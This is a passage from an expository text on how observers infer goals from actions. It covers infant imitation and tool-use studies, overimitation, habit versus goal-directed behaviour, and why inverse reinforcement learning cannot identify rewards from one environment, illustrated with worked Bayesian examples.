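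Gerson and colleagues used this measure with 48 infants aged 8 months. Each infant watched an experimenter pull cloths to get toys and had several chances to try it. By the end, 25 were pulling planfully on at least three out of four attempts. All 48 then took the same looking test as the infants in the 2005 cloth study. The planful infants looked about 2.4 seconds longer when the woman went for a new toy. The others looked about 2.7 seconds longer when she went for a new cloth.

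The less skilled infants therefore responded systematically, and they seem to have thought that the woman wanted the cloth. This fits Woo and Spelke's reading of the 8-month-olds who preferred the Means-Helper. Gerson and colleagues point out that infants learning to use a tool also attend to the tool first and only later to what it brings them.

In a further experiment, other infants of the same age only watched the cloth-pulling. They saw 24 planful pulls on average, while the infants in the first experiment had made about six, but the infants who watched still showed no preference in the looking test. This is a problem for the simplest account of what practice does, which is that it teaches infants that pulling a cloth brings the toy. Watching should have taught them that too, unless infants of this age are poor at learning it from other people's actions.

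However, Gerson and colleagues didn't decide which infants would become planful. They found no difference between the two groups in age, attention or skill before training, but some other difference could have made certain infants both quicker to learn and better at understanding the woman. The link was also weak, since planfulness before and after training together explained only about 5% of the variation in the infants' looking.

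Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, ran a stronger test of training. They randomly assigned 80 infants aged 9 months to practise with a cane either before or after a test. In the test, an experimenter hooked a cane around one of two toys, said "Oooh!", took the cane away and let the infant choose a toy. Infants who practised first chose the experimenter's toy 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those tested first, which is hardly more than chance.

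Practice made the most difference for infants whose parents said they were not yet good at tasks like pulling a string to get a toy. Among infants tested before practising, those who were better at such tasks chose the experimenter's toy more often. General motor development did not predict their choices in the same way, so the benefit seems to come specifically from experience with using means to reach a goal.

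But how well an infant had learned to use the cane did not predict its choices, although it had in the 2008 and 2015 studies. One possible reason, which Chung and colleagues mention, is that infants in their study got the toy after every attempt, even a failed one, unlike in the earlier studies. Perhaps infants don't need to master a tool to understand it, as long as their attempts with it regularly end with the toy. Or an infant who has learned that the toy inside a cane's hook is the one that arrives might simply choose that toy, without considering what the experimenter wanted.

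Other evidence suggests that infants can learn about a tool without using it. In *The Roles of Observation and Manipulation in Learning to Use a Tool*, Somogyi, Ara and colleagues gave infants a five-minute session with a rake once a week for six weeks. By 16 months, infants who had only watched an adult fetch an object with the rake had become better at using it, while infants who had handled the rake and moved other objects with it had not. The study measured what infants could do, not how they understood other people, and the infants were older than those in the cloth and cane studies. Still, it is evidence against the idea that watching teaches infants nothing about tools.

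The case that experience is necessary looks even weaker for simple goals. In a 2005 study, 3-month-olds who had used Velcro-covered mittens to pick up toys later responded to the goal of another person's reach, while untrained infants did not. But Woo argues that infants can infer the goal of a reach before they have any experience reaching. The 11-month-olds who watched the benchmark's animations had never moved around a grid either, and they still expected the shapes to take the shorter path.

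*The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) describes a view that fits both sets of results, in which infants use their own experience as well as visible cues, such as whether an action has a striking effect. The training studies are consistent with this view if practice is one good way to learn what an unfamiliar tool does, but they do not show that it is the only way. By 12 months, infants understand someone else's cloth-pulling without laboratory training, although most will have pulled plenty of cloths at home.

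## Why children copy steps that do nothing

Once infants can handle toys, researchers don't have to rely on how long infants look at things. An adult can perform an action with the toys and then hand them over, so researchers can see which parts the infant copies. An infant who sees a step as only a means to a goal should be willing to replace it or leave it out.

In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants of both ages usually put it in the house without copying the hopping or the noises. When there was no house, they copied the adult's actions much more often. The infants seem to have left out the hopping when the house made the adult's goal clearer.

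### A lamp lit with the forehead

Infants sometimes copy an inefficient way of doing something, even when its result is obvious. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely describe a 2002 experiment in which Gergely, Király and a colleague showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and lit a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later touched the lamp with their own heads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did.

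The researchers called this rational imitation. An adult with her hands full has to use her head, but an infant with free hands doesn't have to. If the adult uses her head when her hands are free, she presumably has a reason, so using the head may matter. But all the infants also used their hands, typically before trying their heads, so they already had an easier way to light the lamp. Király and colleagues now consider the original explanation too flexible, because it treated both copying and not copying as signs of rationality.

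There are also two simpler explanations. One is that infants rest their hands on the table when they bend down, so they may find it easier to copy an adult who does the same. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments by Markus Paulus and others in which infants copied most when the adult's hands were on the table, even if she was holding a ball in each. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) argues that these results could have other explanations.

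The other explanation is that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may distract infants from what she does with her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, tested this by having the adult wrap herself up before a warm-up game, so that infants could get used to the blanket. In another condition, they left her hands free but put two red smileys on the table as a distraction.

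| The adult when she lit the lamp | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands free, with smileys on the table | 8 of 15 |
| Holding a blanket she had just put on | 4 of 14 |
| Holding a blanket she had worn throughout the warm-up | 11 of 15 |

The result in the last row is hard to reconcile with rational imitation, because the adult's hands were as full as before and the infants had seen this for longer. This result also counts against the movement explanation. The result from the smiley group is weaker evidence because it did not differ reliably from that of either original group.

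Király and colleagues answered with an experiment on 69 infants. Some watched an adult who looked at them and called them by name, and others watched an adult across the room who ignored them. The blanket affected copying only when the adult engaged with the infant. Both groups saw the same blanket and the same postures, so neither simpler explanation accounts for this difference. The infants also copied loosely. Of the 28 who copied, only three began with the forehead, while the rest used a mouth, nose or cheek, or just leaned close. They seem to have been trying to touch the lamp with their heads rather than reproduce a movement.

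On their new account, infants take eye contact and speech as signs that the adult is teaching them something. The infant learns that the final goal is to light the lamp and that touching it is a subgoal. If the adult used her head when she could have used her hands, the infant adds another subgoal, touching the lamp with the head, without knowing why it should be done that way.

That still doesn't explain Beisert and colleagues' result with the familiar blanket. In two studies with a total of 63 children, Heimann and colleagues also found no difference between visible and covered hands, although the adults in these studies didn't pretend to be cold. So the lamp experiment is weak evidence that infants consider what an adult could have done instead.

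*Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) provides better evidence, because its experiment had no blanket to distract the infants and no awkward posture for them to copy. An adult made a toy dog jump down the chimney of a toy house. When the door had been locked, 7 of 16 infants later used the chimney, compared with 13 of 16 when the door had been open. However, the difference appeared only on the second of two attempts.

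### Copying what visibly does nothing

In 2005, the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged 3 and 4 how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which was useless, and then into a hole in the front, which led to the reward. The chimpanzees usually copied both steps when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped the useless one when it was transparent. The children copied both steps in both cases.

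Psychologists call it overimitation when children copy steps of a demonstration that visibly do nothing towards its result. In 2007, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil trained preschoolers to point out which of an adult's actions were silly and unnecessary, and later told them to leave out anything silly. The children still copied the useless steps.

Overimitation, the copying of steps that do nothing, appears between 18 months and 3 years and increases into adulthood, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (2025). In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had someone posing as a visitor open it with some useless steps. Most of the children and adults who saw this copied every useless step, though they didn't know they were in an experiment.

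Overimitation also occurs outside Western countries. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) describes a consistent pattern across tasks and cultures, and *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys do it more than girls across cultures. But the amount varies. In 2015, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found little overimitation among children of the Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin. Any explanation therefore has to allow for what children learn from the people around them.

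### Perhaps the step works

Lyons and his colleagues thought that when children see an adult deliberately do something to an object, they automatically assume the action is part of how the object works. Their best evidence is that the children kept copying when told not to, but largely stopped when the useless step involved an object that wasn't connected to the box. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) similarly reports that children copied less when the adult used different tools for the useless and useful steps.

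A child doesn't have to be confused to suspect that a step might matter. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children’s imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical* *evidence*, built a Bayesian model of a child who is working out which actions make a toy play music. The child sees sequences of three actions, such as knock, stretch, roll, and considers whether the whole sequence is needed or only the end of it. Before seeing any evidence, the probability that a sequence of $n$ actions works is

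$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-b(n-2)}}.$$

A low $p$ means the child expects few ways to work the toy, and a high $b$ means the child expects adults not to waste actions. The values that best fitted the children's behaviour were $p=0.1$ and $b=1.4$. With these values, a sequence of three actions has a prior probability of 31%, compared with 10% for two actions and 3% for one.

In the first experiment, an adult told 81 preschoolers that she didn't know how the toy worked, then tried five sequences. In one condition, the toy played only after the sequence ABC. In another, it played after any sequence ending in BC, and in a third, after any ending in C. A second experiment, with 27 other children, repeated the BC pattern, but the adult said she knew how the toy worked and would show them. The table shows how many children performed each kind of sequence on their first try.

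| What made the toy play | Whole sequence | Only BC | Only C | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Anything ending in BC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Anything ending in C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Anything ending in BC, shown by a teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children in the second row performed BC alone, which nobody had shown them. Under the model, the probability that BC works by itself is about 79% after those demonstrations. But the longer sequences also work, so a child who picks among the working sequences at random would choose BC only about half the time. Copying an unnecessary step is then quite reasonable, because it's a safe way to get the music.

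The teacher changes the inference because she chose what to show. The model assumes that she picks actions $a$, with their effect $e$, that make the learner believe the true hypothesis $h$:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid h)\;\propto\;P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid a,e).$$

If BC were enough, a helpful teacher would probably have shown BC on its own. She always showed three actions, so perhaps all three matter. None of the children she taught tried BC alone.

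Nearly half of those children did something else, and each child gave only one answer, so the model describes groups better than individuals. The children also couldn't see how the toy worked (the experimenters triggered the music remotely), which makes a useless step look plausible. In the follow-up *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues gave 39 children and 21 capuchin monkeys a task with two actions and a reward. They concluded that the children, but not the monkeys, combined physical and social information when deciding what to copy.

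### Perhaps that is how people do it

When the box is transparent, it is harder to argue that children copy a useless step because they suspect it works. In 2011, Ben Kenward and two colleagues asked 5-year-olds about the steps they had seen. Most didn't say that the useless step was necessary, although most did say so about a comparable step that was. They were also unsure what the useless step was for. Kenward's team concluded that children learn a norm about how the task ought to be done. In a 2012 study, which Király and colleagues also cite, preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary. Many objected when a puppet left such steps out, which is hard to explain if they were only being cautious about how the box worked.

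Children may also copy to get on with someone. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank (2011) had preschoolers watch two adults open a box, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other gave the child the box. Children copied the useless steps only when they got the box from the adult who had performed them. Even infants treat copying as a sign of a relationship. Kudrnova, Spelke and Thomas (2024) found in *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* that infants expect someone who has copied another person to respond to that person's distress.

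But a wish to please the demonstrator can't fully explain the copying. In the study by Király and colleagues, 14-month-olds who had seen the adult light the lamp with her head copied her a week later about as often when she was absent as when she was there, though the groups were small. The zoo visitors had no particular reason to please a stranger. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) studied 94 children aged 5 to 8 and found that the older ones copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, but also copied more when the demonstrator didn't make eye contact. The eye contact result fits poorly with the idea that children copy to be friendly, and with the idea that eye contact makes them treat a demonstration as a lesson.

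The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and the psychologist Cristine Legare propose that people take a "ritual stance" toward actions with no visible purpose, in which they stop asking how the action works, treat it as a convention, and attend to the exact movements. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) report finding that children copy an adult more exactly if she moves an object and puts it back than if she leaves it somewhere new. Rohan Kapitány and Nielsen found that adults regarded a drink as special after someone had performed ritual gestures over it, although they didn't think the drink had physically changed.

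One result doesn't fit the ritual stance. Király and colleagues had an adult lean towards the lamp and stop about 2 centimetres short, so that it stayed dark. Infants should have copied this pointless bow more faithfully than a useful head touch, but they copied it less. Perhaps the dark lamp gave them no reason to copy the bow. The mouse without a house had no destination either, but its movements came with entertaining noises, which may have given infants a reason to copy them.

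### When the movement is the goal

Schachner and Carey explain this copying without assuming a special stance. In standard inverse planning, the possible goals are outcomes in the world, such as reaching an object. If people can also consider the movement itself as a possible goal, ordinary goal inference will sometimes lead them to conclude that the adult's goal was the movement. A child who copies that goal will then copy the movement too.

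In one experiment, adults watched an animated character, Tim, jump and slide left and right. When the scene contained balls and boxes, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour, all 26 participants said he intended to sort them. When he made the same movements in an empty space, 50 of 102 said he intended just to make those movements. Most of these people also expected the pattern to continue. In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim through the same movements while he slept, and nobody said that moving was his goal.

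The third experiment separated inefficiency from a lack of effect. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box, or towards it and away again, up to five times in all. Nobody named the movement as his goal when he only approached the box, but between 33% and 43% did in every other version, including those in which he finished nearer the box. If a lack of effect triggered a ritual stance, people should have named the movement mostly when Tim ended where he began. Their answers depended instead on whether his path was a sensible way to reach the place where he finished. These were adults judging cartoons, so the result doesn't rule out a ritual stance in children, but it shows that inefficiency can lead people to see a movement as the goal without one.

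People don't see every movement as a goal in itself. Schachner and Carey explain this with the Bayesian Occam's razor, which also applies to stops in a maze. Because there are countless possible movements, a person's goal is much more likely to be reaching a cup than making that exact movement.

A puzzle box illustrates how the extra goal affects the inference. Suppose an adult taps a box with a stick, then opens it and takes out a toy. The tap may help to open the box, it may be part of doing the job properly, or the adult may have wanted only the toy and wasted one unit of effort. The adult would tap every time under the first two explanations, but about 12% of the time under the third if $\beta$ is 2.

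Suppose an observer initially gives "properly" a probability of 5%, and gives "the tap helps" a probability of 30% if the box is opaque but only 0.1% if it is transparent. I made these numbers up for illustration. After three identical demonstrations, the probabilities are as follows.

| Explanation | Opaque box | Transparent box | Transparent box, if the observer can't consider "properly" |
|---|---|---|---|
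| The tap helps to open the box | 85% | 2% | 37% |
| Tapping is part of doing it properly | 14% | 95% | – |
| The adult wanted only the toy | under 1% | 3% | 63% |

Repetition can't distinguish the first two explanations, because both predict the same taps. Only the observer's knowledge of the box can. But after five demonstrations, an observer who has never thought of "properly" is 98% sure that the tap helps, despite being able to see that it doesn't. Sound reasoning that considers too few possible goals can therefore produce a mistaken causal belief, so the causal and normative explanations of overimitation may be closer than they look. The 5% assigned to "properly" is generous, given how many pointless flourishes an adult could add, but even starting at 0.5%, it would be the most likely explanation for the taps on the transparent box, with a probability of 65%.

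Infants may also look for a social purpose when no object explains a movement. Yasuda, Li and colleagues (2025), in *15‐Month‐Olds’ Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts*, showed infants one animated shape copying another's movements. The infants expected the copier to approach the other shape, but showed no such expectation when its movements also took it around an obstacle to an object. They may have decided that the copier only wanted the object, or the object may have kept them from noticing the copying. Yasuda and colleagues also describe a 2018 study in which infants expected two people to be friendly if both had lit a lamp with their heads for no apparent reason, but not if both had their arms wrapped in a blanket.

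Even when a movement is the goal, it may not be a final goal. Schachner and Carey compare such a movement with reaching for an object, which people usually do for some further purpose. Some of their participants thought Tim was dancing, and others thought he was exercising, which is often only a means to health. A child who taps the box properly may care about tapping, about doing things right, or about the person who showed them how, and would tap the same way in each case.

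## Habits that look like goals

People can also take a pointless step without wanting anything from it at the time. Suppose a commuter has driven to the same office every weekday for nine years, and her firm moves out on a Friday. On Monday, her day off, she sets out for the swimming pool, but she turns left at a junction as usual and ends up in the old office's empty car park. Anyone following her would see her take an efficient route to a place she has visited about two thousand times.

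A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the person has often done it there before, whether or not they still want its outcome. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he heads for another door.

### Spoiling the reward

The standard test for a habit is outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then take the rat away from the lever and make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or making it feel sick after eating. When they return the rat to the lever, pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't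 learn from new results.

If the rat presses the lever to get the food, it should now press less. Moderately trained rats do, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. Lever-pressing starts as a goal-directed action, which depends on the rat knowing that the lever brings food and on how much it wants food now. With enough repetition, it becomes a habit.

The firm's move similarly devalues the commuter's usual outcome. She knows there is no work for her at the old building, but she drives there anyway.

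### How a planning model explains the trip

Under inverse planning, the left turn must come from either something the commuter wants or a random error. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the turn wastes 4 units of driving if she wants the pool. She would then turn left about 2% of the time if she wanted the pool and 98% of the time if she wanted to reach the old office. An observer who knows about the move might initially give the old office only a 5% chance of being her goal.

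A second observer also considers habit, giving a 20% chance that she has a habit strong enough to make her turn left every time, whatever she wants. The table shows what each observer believes after one such trip, and after a second on Tuesday, when she again has the day off. (The starting numbers are only illustrative, and the results are rounded.)

| Explanation | Planning only, one trip | Planning only, two trips | Habit allowed, one trip | Habit allowed, two trips |
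|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be at the old office | 74% | 99% | 19% | 20% |
| She wants the pool and made a random error | 26% | 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| She wants the pool and turned out of habit | – | – | 75% | 80% |

The second trip makes the first observer almost certain but gives the second observer very little evidence, because a strong habit and a wish to be at the office both predict it. Lowering $\beta$ wouldn't fix the first observer's model, because a low $\beta$ makes all sorts of errors more likely, whereas a habit produces the same error each time.

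The result depends heavily on the probability the observer assigns to habit beforehand. If that probability were 2% instead of 20%, the old office would still be the most likely goal after one trip, at 58%.

### Do people allow for habit?

In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether people consider habit when they interpret actions. The team included Baker, whose earlier maze models assumed that agents plan.

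In the first experiment, 264 people saw a map on which someone took the shortest route between work and home either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% expected the traveller to take it, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the new shortcuts. The observers therefore probably underestimated the effect of habit, although the two tasks weren't identical.

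The researchers then told the participants that the traveller had ignored the shortcut. In their explanations, 43% of the two-trip group and 57% of the eight-trip group mentioned habit, routine or something similar. The researchers told 51 other people that a driver might have formed a habit. These people's estimates of the chance that he would miss the shortcut rose with the number of days he had commuted, levelling off at around 50%. Another 33 people answered a similar question that didn't mention habit, and their estimates did not reliably rise.

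People were more likely to expect habit in a story about a doorknob. A man starts a new job and learns that his office doorknob will jam if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale where 100 meant definitely clockwise. Their average prediction was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. In another experiment, where his home knobs turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first.

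Other participants learned that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague for the day. Forty-one of them chose an explanation for each version of the story.

| Explanation | His home knobs turn anticlockwise | His home knobs turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to turning knobs this way | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
| He wanted to trap his colleague | 1 | 5 |

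People also blamed him less when habit could explain the mistake. Their average blame rating was 48 out of 100, compared with 69 when it couldn't. So observers can use habit to explain away an apparent goal. But this was an easy case, because the story described the man's home doorknobs and few people want to trap a colleague on their first day. The commuter's case is harder, because she might have an ordinary reason to visit her old office, such as collecting an umbrella.

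### When the choice of goal is the habit

The commuter's habit may be the decision to get to the office, not the left turn. Every weekday for nine years, she has begun the morning with that decision, then worked out how to get there given the traffic. She might decide out of habit and still plan the drive carefully.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, explain why this arrangement would be useful. A person could pursue so many goals at any moment that evaluating them all would take too long. It is quicker to remember which goals have been rewarding in similar situations. For example, a journalist can decide every day to get interviews without much thought, but interviewing a president takes a different plan from interviewing a dissident.

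*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) found evidence that people do this. As Kool and colleagues describe the task, participants chose between two of four possible actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. Each action also had the same small chance of leading to a green state.

Suppose a participant chooses action 1, presumably aiming for blue, but lands on green and gets a reward. This is no reason to aim for blue again, because every action was equally likely to lead to green. But even when participants later chose between different actions, the reward made them more inclined to choose action 3, which also leads to blue. A habit of choosing action 1 can't explain this. The reward seems to have reinforced the choice of blue as a goal.

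A person could keep pursuing a subgoal after it has stopped serving its purpose. The commuter used to go to the office to work, and she may still choose it as her destination when there is no work there. Suppose on Monday she finds the usual road closed just after the junction, looks at a map and takes a detour to the old office. If her habit were only a sequence of turns, the closure would have interrupted it and she would probably have remembered the pool.

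An observer who allows only for habitual movements will therefore treat the detour as strong evidence of a goal. If she could again save 4 units of driving on the way to the pool by giving up on the office at the closure, her detour raises the probability that she wants to be at the office from 19% to 93%. The observer is right that she is heading for the office on purpose, but would be wrong to conclude that she values being there.

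A habitual goal is harder to detect than a habitual movement. A habitual movement is rigid, so it goes wrong when circumstances change, but someone with a habitual goal adapts and reaches the same place by different routes. People in the maze experiments inferred a stop from this kind of evidence.

The three tests for telling a means from an end can also give the wrong answer. The commuter doesn't skip the office when she has no work to do there, doesn't swap it for an easier way of earning her salary, and stops when she arrives. We would expect the same behavior if she wanted to be at the office for its own sake. The tests rely on people reconsidering a step when its purpose disappears, and she hasn't done so.

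The experiment involved small choices on a computer, so it doesn't show how long people would keep pursuing a goal after its purpose had gone. The psychologists Kruglanski and Szumowska claim more broadly that habits are themselves driven by goals. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* discusses their view with the example of someone who drives to work by mistake, and points out that the trip still doesn't serve the driver's main goal at the time.

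### Are human habits common?

The more easily people form habits, the more an observer should allow for them. Psychologists have had surprising difficulty producing habits in the laboratory. By 2018, only one study had shown that extensive training made people less sensitive to devaluation, as it does in rats. That year, de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts of their own, all of which failed to show this effect.

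In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to each wrist by pressing foot pedals. Some had two practice trials for each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Participants responded 74% less to the signal for that wrist and only 2% less to the other, and the amount of training made no reliable difference. Another experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials for each signal, and found a similar result. Two of the other attempts used the task from the original successful study, in which people pressed keys for snacks.

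One reply is that people do form habits in these experiments but can override them when they have time to think. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues trained people to give particular responses to particular signals, then changed which response was correct. According to *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026), longer training made people more likely to give the old response, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Other researchers have replicated the effect of time pressure several times.

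However, a participant who gives the old response in this task still wants to answer correctly and picks the wrong response under pressure, which is different from pursuing an unwanted outcome. Rafei and colleagues compared the two kinds of test after six days of similar training, giving participants 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. Time pressure brought out old responses in the 28 people who had to switch to a new response, but not in the 29 who had to avoid earning a devalued outcome. Hardwick and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence for habitual movements than for habits that would pass the devaluation test.

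Researchers can also mistake a goal for a habit. Two teams that repeated the original snack experiment found that, even with little training, many participants kept pressing for a snack after eating plenty of it. Both teams concluded that the task had produced habits quickly. But participants might not have been full, or might have wanted to save the snack for later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, reanalysed both sets of data and found that people were more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had done less to reduce their desire for it.

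In their own experiment with 107 people, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Again, extra training did not make people less sensitive to the change. When the researchers sorted participants by how much they adjusted, 40 of the 52 with more training fell into the more sensitive group, compared with 31 of the 55 with less. Those who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, so some of them may have misunderstood the instructions and still been trying to earn it.

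Other recent results are mixed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that another standard test from animal research also fails. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a mobile app made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found an effect of extensive training without time pressure, in a task where people had to keep a plan in mind over several steps.

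These experiments give little reason to think that a few days of practice will make attentive people pursue things they no longer want. They are weaker evidence about a distracted driver with nine years of practice. An observer should therefore take habit seriously as an explanation for old routines, but not for every puzzling action.

### What does a habit store?

Even if the commuter's trip is a habit, it may contain some information about what she used to value. In the theory that Kool and colleagues describe, a habit stores a cached value, which is a running estimate of how rewarding an action has been. Another theory, which Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019, is that habits store no value and simply grow stronger with repetition. If $r$ is the reward from the latest trip and $\alpha$ is the rate of learning, simple versions of the two theories update the cached value $Q$ and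 the habit strength $H$ after each trip like this:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q)\qquad\qquad H\leftarrow H+\alpha(1-H).$$

Suppose two drivers each make the same trip 20 times, with cached value $Q$ and habit strength $H$ both starting at 0 and $\alpha$ set to 0.1. One driver gets a reward of 10 each time and the other gets 2. Their cached values end up at about 8.8 and 1.8, but their habit strengths are both 0.88. A cached value therefore resembles a preference, though it may be out of date. Habit strength reflects only how often someone has done something, and they might have done it because they had no alternative.

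The theories also make different predictions when the reward stops. After ten more trips without it, the first driver's cached value falls to about 3.1, while the habit strength rises to 0.96.

Some evidence suggests that habits can form independently of how valuable a response is. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from its value. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these habits had little relation to measures based on value. In an exploratory analysis, the mobile app study also found that learning cached values was associated with goal-directed behaviour rather than habit. If this is right, an observer who treats the strength of a habit as the strength of a preference will often be wrong even about what the person preferred in the past.

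### Telling a habit from a final goal

We can't tell from a single trip to the old office whether the commuter went there out of habit or because she values being there, but other observations can help. The table lists what we would expect her to do in each case, assuming that her weekday morning routine triggers any habit.

| What happens | Habitual movement | Habitual choice of goal | The office is a final goal |
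|---|---|---|---|
| The usual road is closed | She remembers the pool | She finds another way to the office | She finds another way to the office |
| She sets out from a friend's house one afternoon | She goes to the pool | She goes to the pool | She may still go to the office |
| She has time to think, and the trip would be expensive | She goes to the pool | She probably goes to the pool | She goes if being there is worth the price |
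| She arrives and notices where she is | She leaves | She leaves | She stays for a while |

The closed road reveals a habitual movement but not a habitual goal. To detect a habitual goal, the observer needs to see what she chooses when her situation changes or after she has thought about the choice. Kool and colleagues predict that people will rely less on habitual goals when the stakes are higher, which would make an expensive trip especially informative. An observer who can't arrange such changes has to wait for them to happen.

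Each observation also has other possible explanations. She might leave the car park because she has already collected her umbrella, or skip an expensive trip because she likes the old office only a little. The devaluation studies show a further difficulty, which is that the observer has to know the outcome has lost its value for her.

Someone can do something out of habit and also value it for its own sake. A man who runs every morning may put on his shoes without thinking and still love running. If he runs with a bad cold one morning and hates every minute, that suggests he ran out of habit that day, but it doesn't show that he has stopped caring about running.

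## Why one environment leaves means and ends confounded

Habits and mistakes make goals harder to infer, but some of the difficulty would remain without them. Suppose an observer knows exactly how an agent turns its wants into actions, and can watch it in one place for as long as they like. Several different sets of wants may still fit everything the agent does. (An observer who also has to work out how the agent plans is worse off still.)

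### A key and a chest

An agent stands in a corridor. A key lies two steps ahead, and a locked chest stands three steps beyond the key. Each step costs 1, and the agent can stop wherever it likes. It walks to the key, picks it up, walks on, opens the chest and stops. Here are three reward functions it might have:

- Reward A gives 10 for opening the chest.
- Reward B gives 6 for opening the chest and 4 for picking up the key.
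- Reward C gives 10 for opening the chest and 4 for picking up the key, but takes 4 away when the agent finishes with the key, whether or not it has opened the chest.

| What the agent does | Worth under A | Worth under B | Worth under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetches the key and stops | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Fetches the key and opens the chest | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The full walk is the best plan under all three, so an agent that plans perfectly will take it every time.

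The walk does rule out some rewards. An agent that wanted only the key, and valued it at 10, would stop at the key with 8 rather than walk on and end with 5. Let the chest be worth $c$ and the key $k$. The full walk is a best plan if $c\ge 3$, so that the last three steps are worth taking, and $c+k\ge 5$, so that the whole trip is. Infinitely many pairs meet both conditions, including some in which $k$ is negative. For example, an agent that values the chest at 10 and handling the key at −4 takes the same walk, so the observer can't tell whether the agent likes or dislikes the key.

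Ng and Russell worked out the general version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Let $R$ list the reward for each state, let $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and let $P_a$ hold the same probabilities if it always took action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

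$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0.$$

The inverse adds up the reward the agent can expect from each state onwards under its policy. The whole expression is the advantage of the policy's next move over $a$, up to a discount factor. Each row gives a linear inequality like $c\ge 3$. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because every action is then equally good.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by the widest margin. If stopping is the only alternative, the margin is $c+k-5$ at the start and $c-3$ at the key. Valuing the chest widens both margins, but valuing the key widens only the first. A learner using this rule with 10 points to assign would therefore put them all on the chest. That is a sensible guess about most keys, but it comes from the rule rather than from the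 agent's behaviour.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a similar example with a maze. An agent always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square $y$ and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. The subgoal model of Baker and colleagues had the same problem with stops that lie on the shortest route, and a more sophisticated model of the same optimal paths wouldn't fix it.

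### Rewards that the agent pays back

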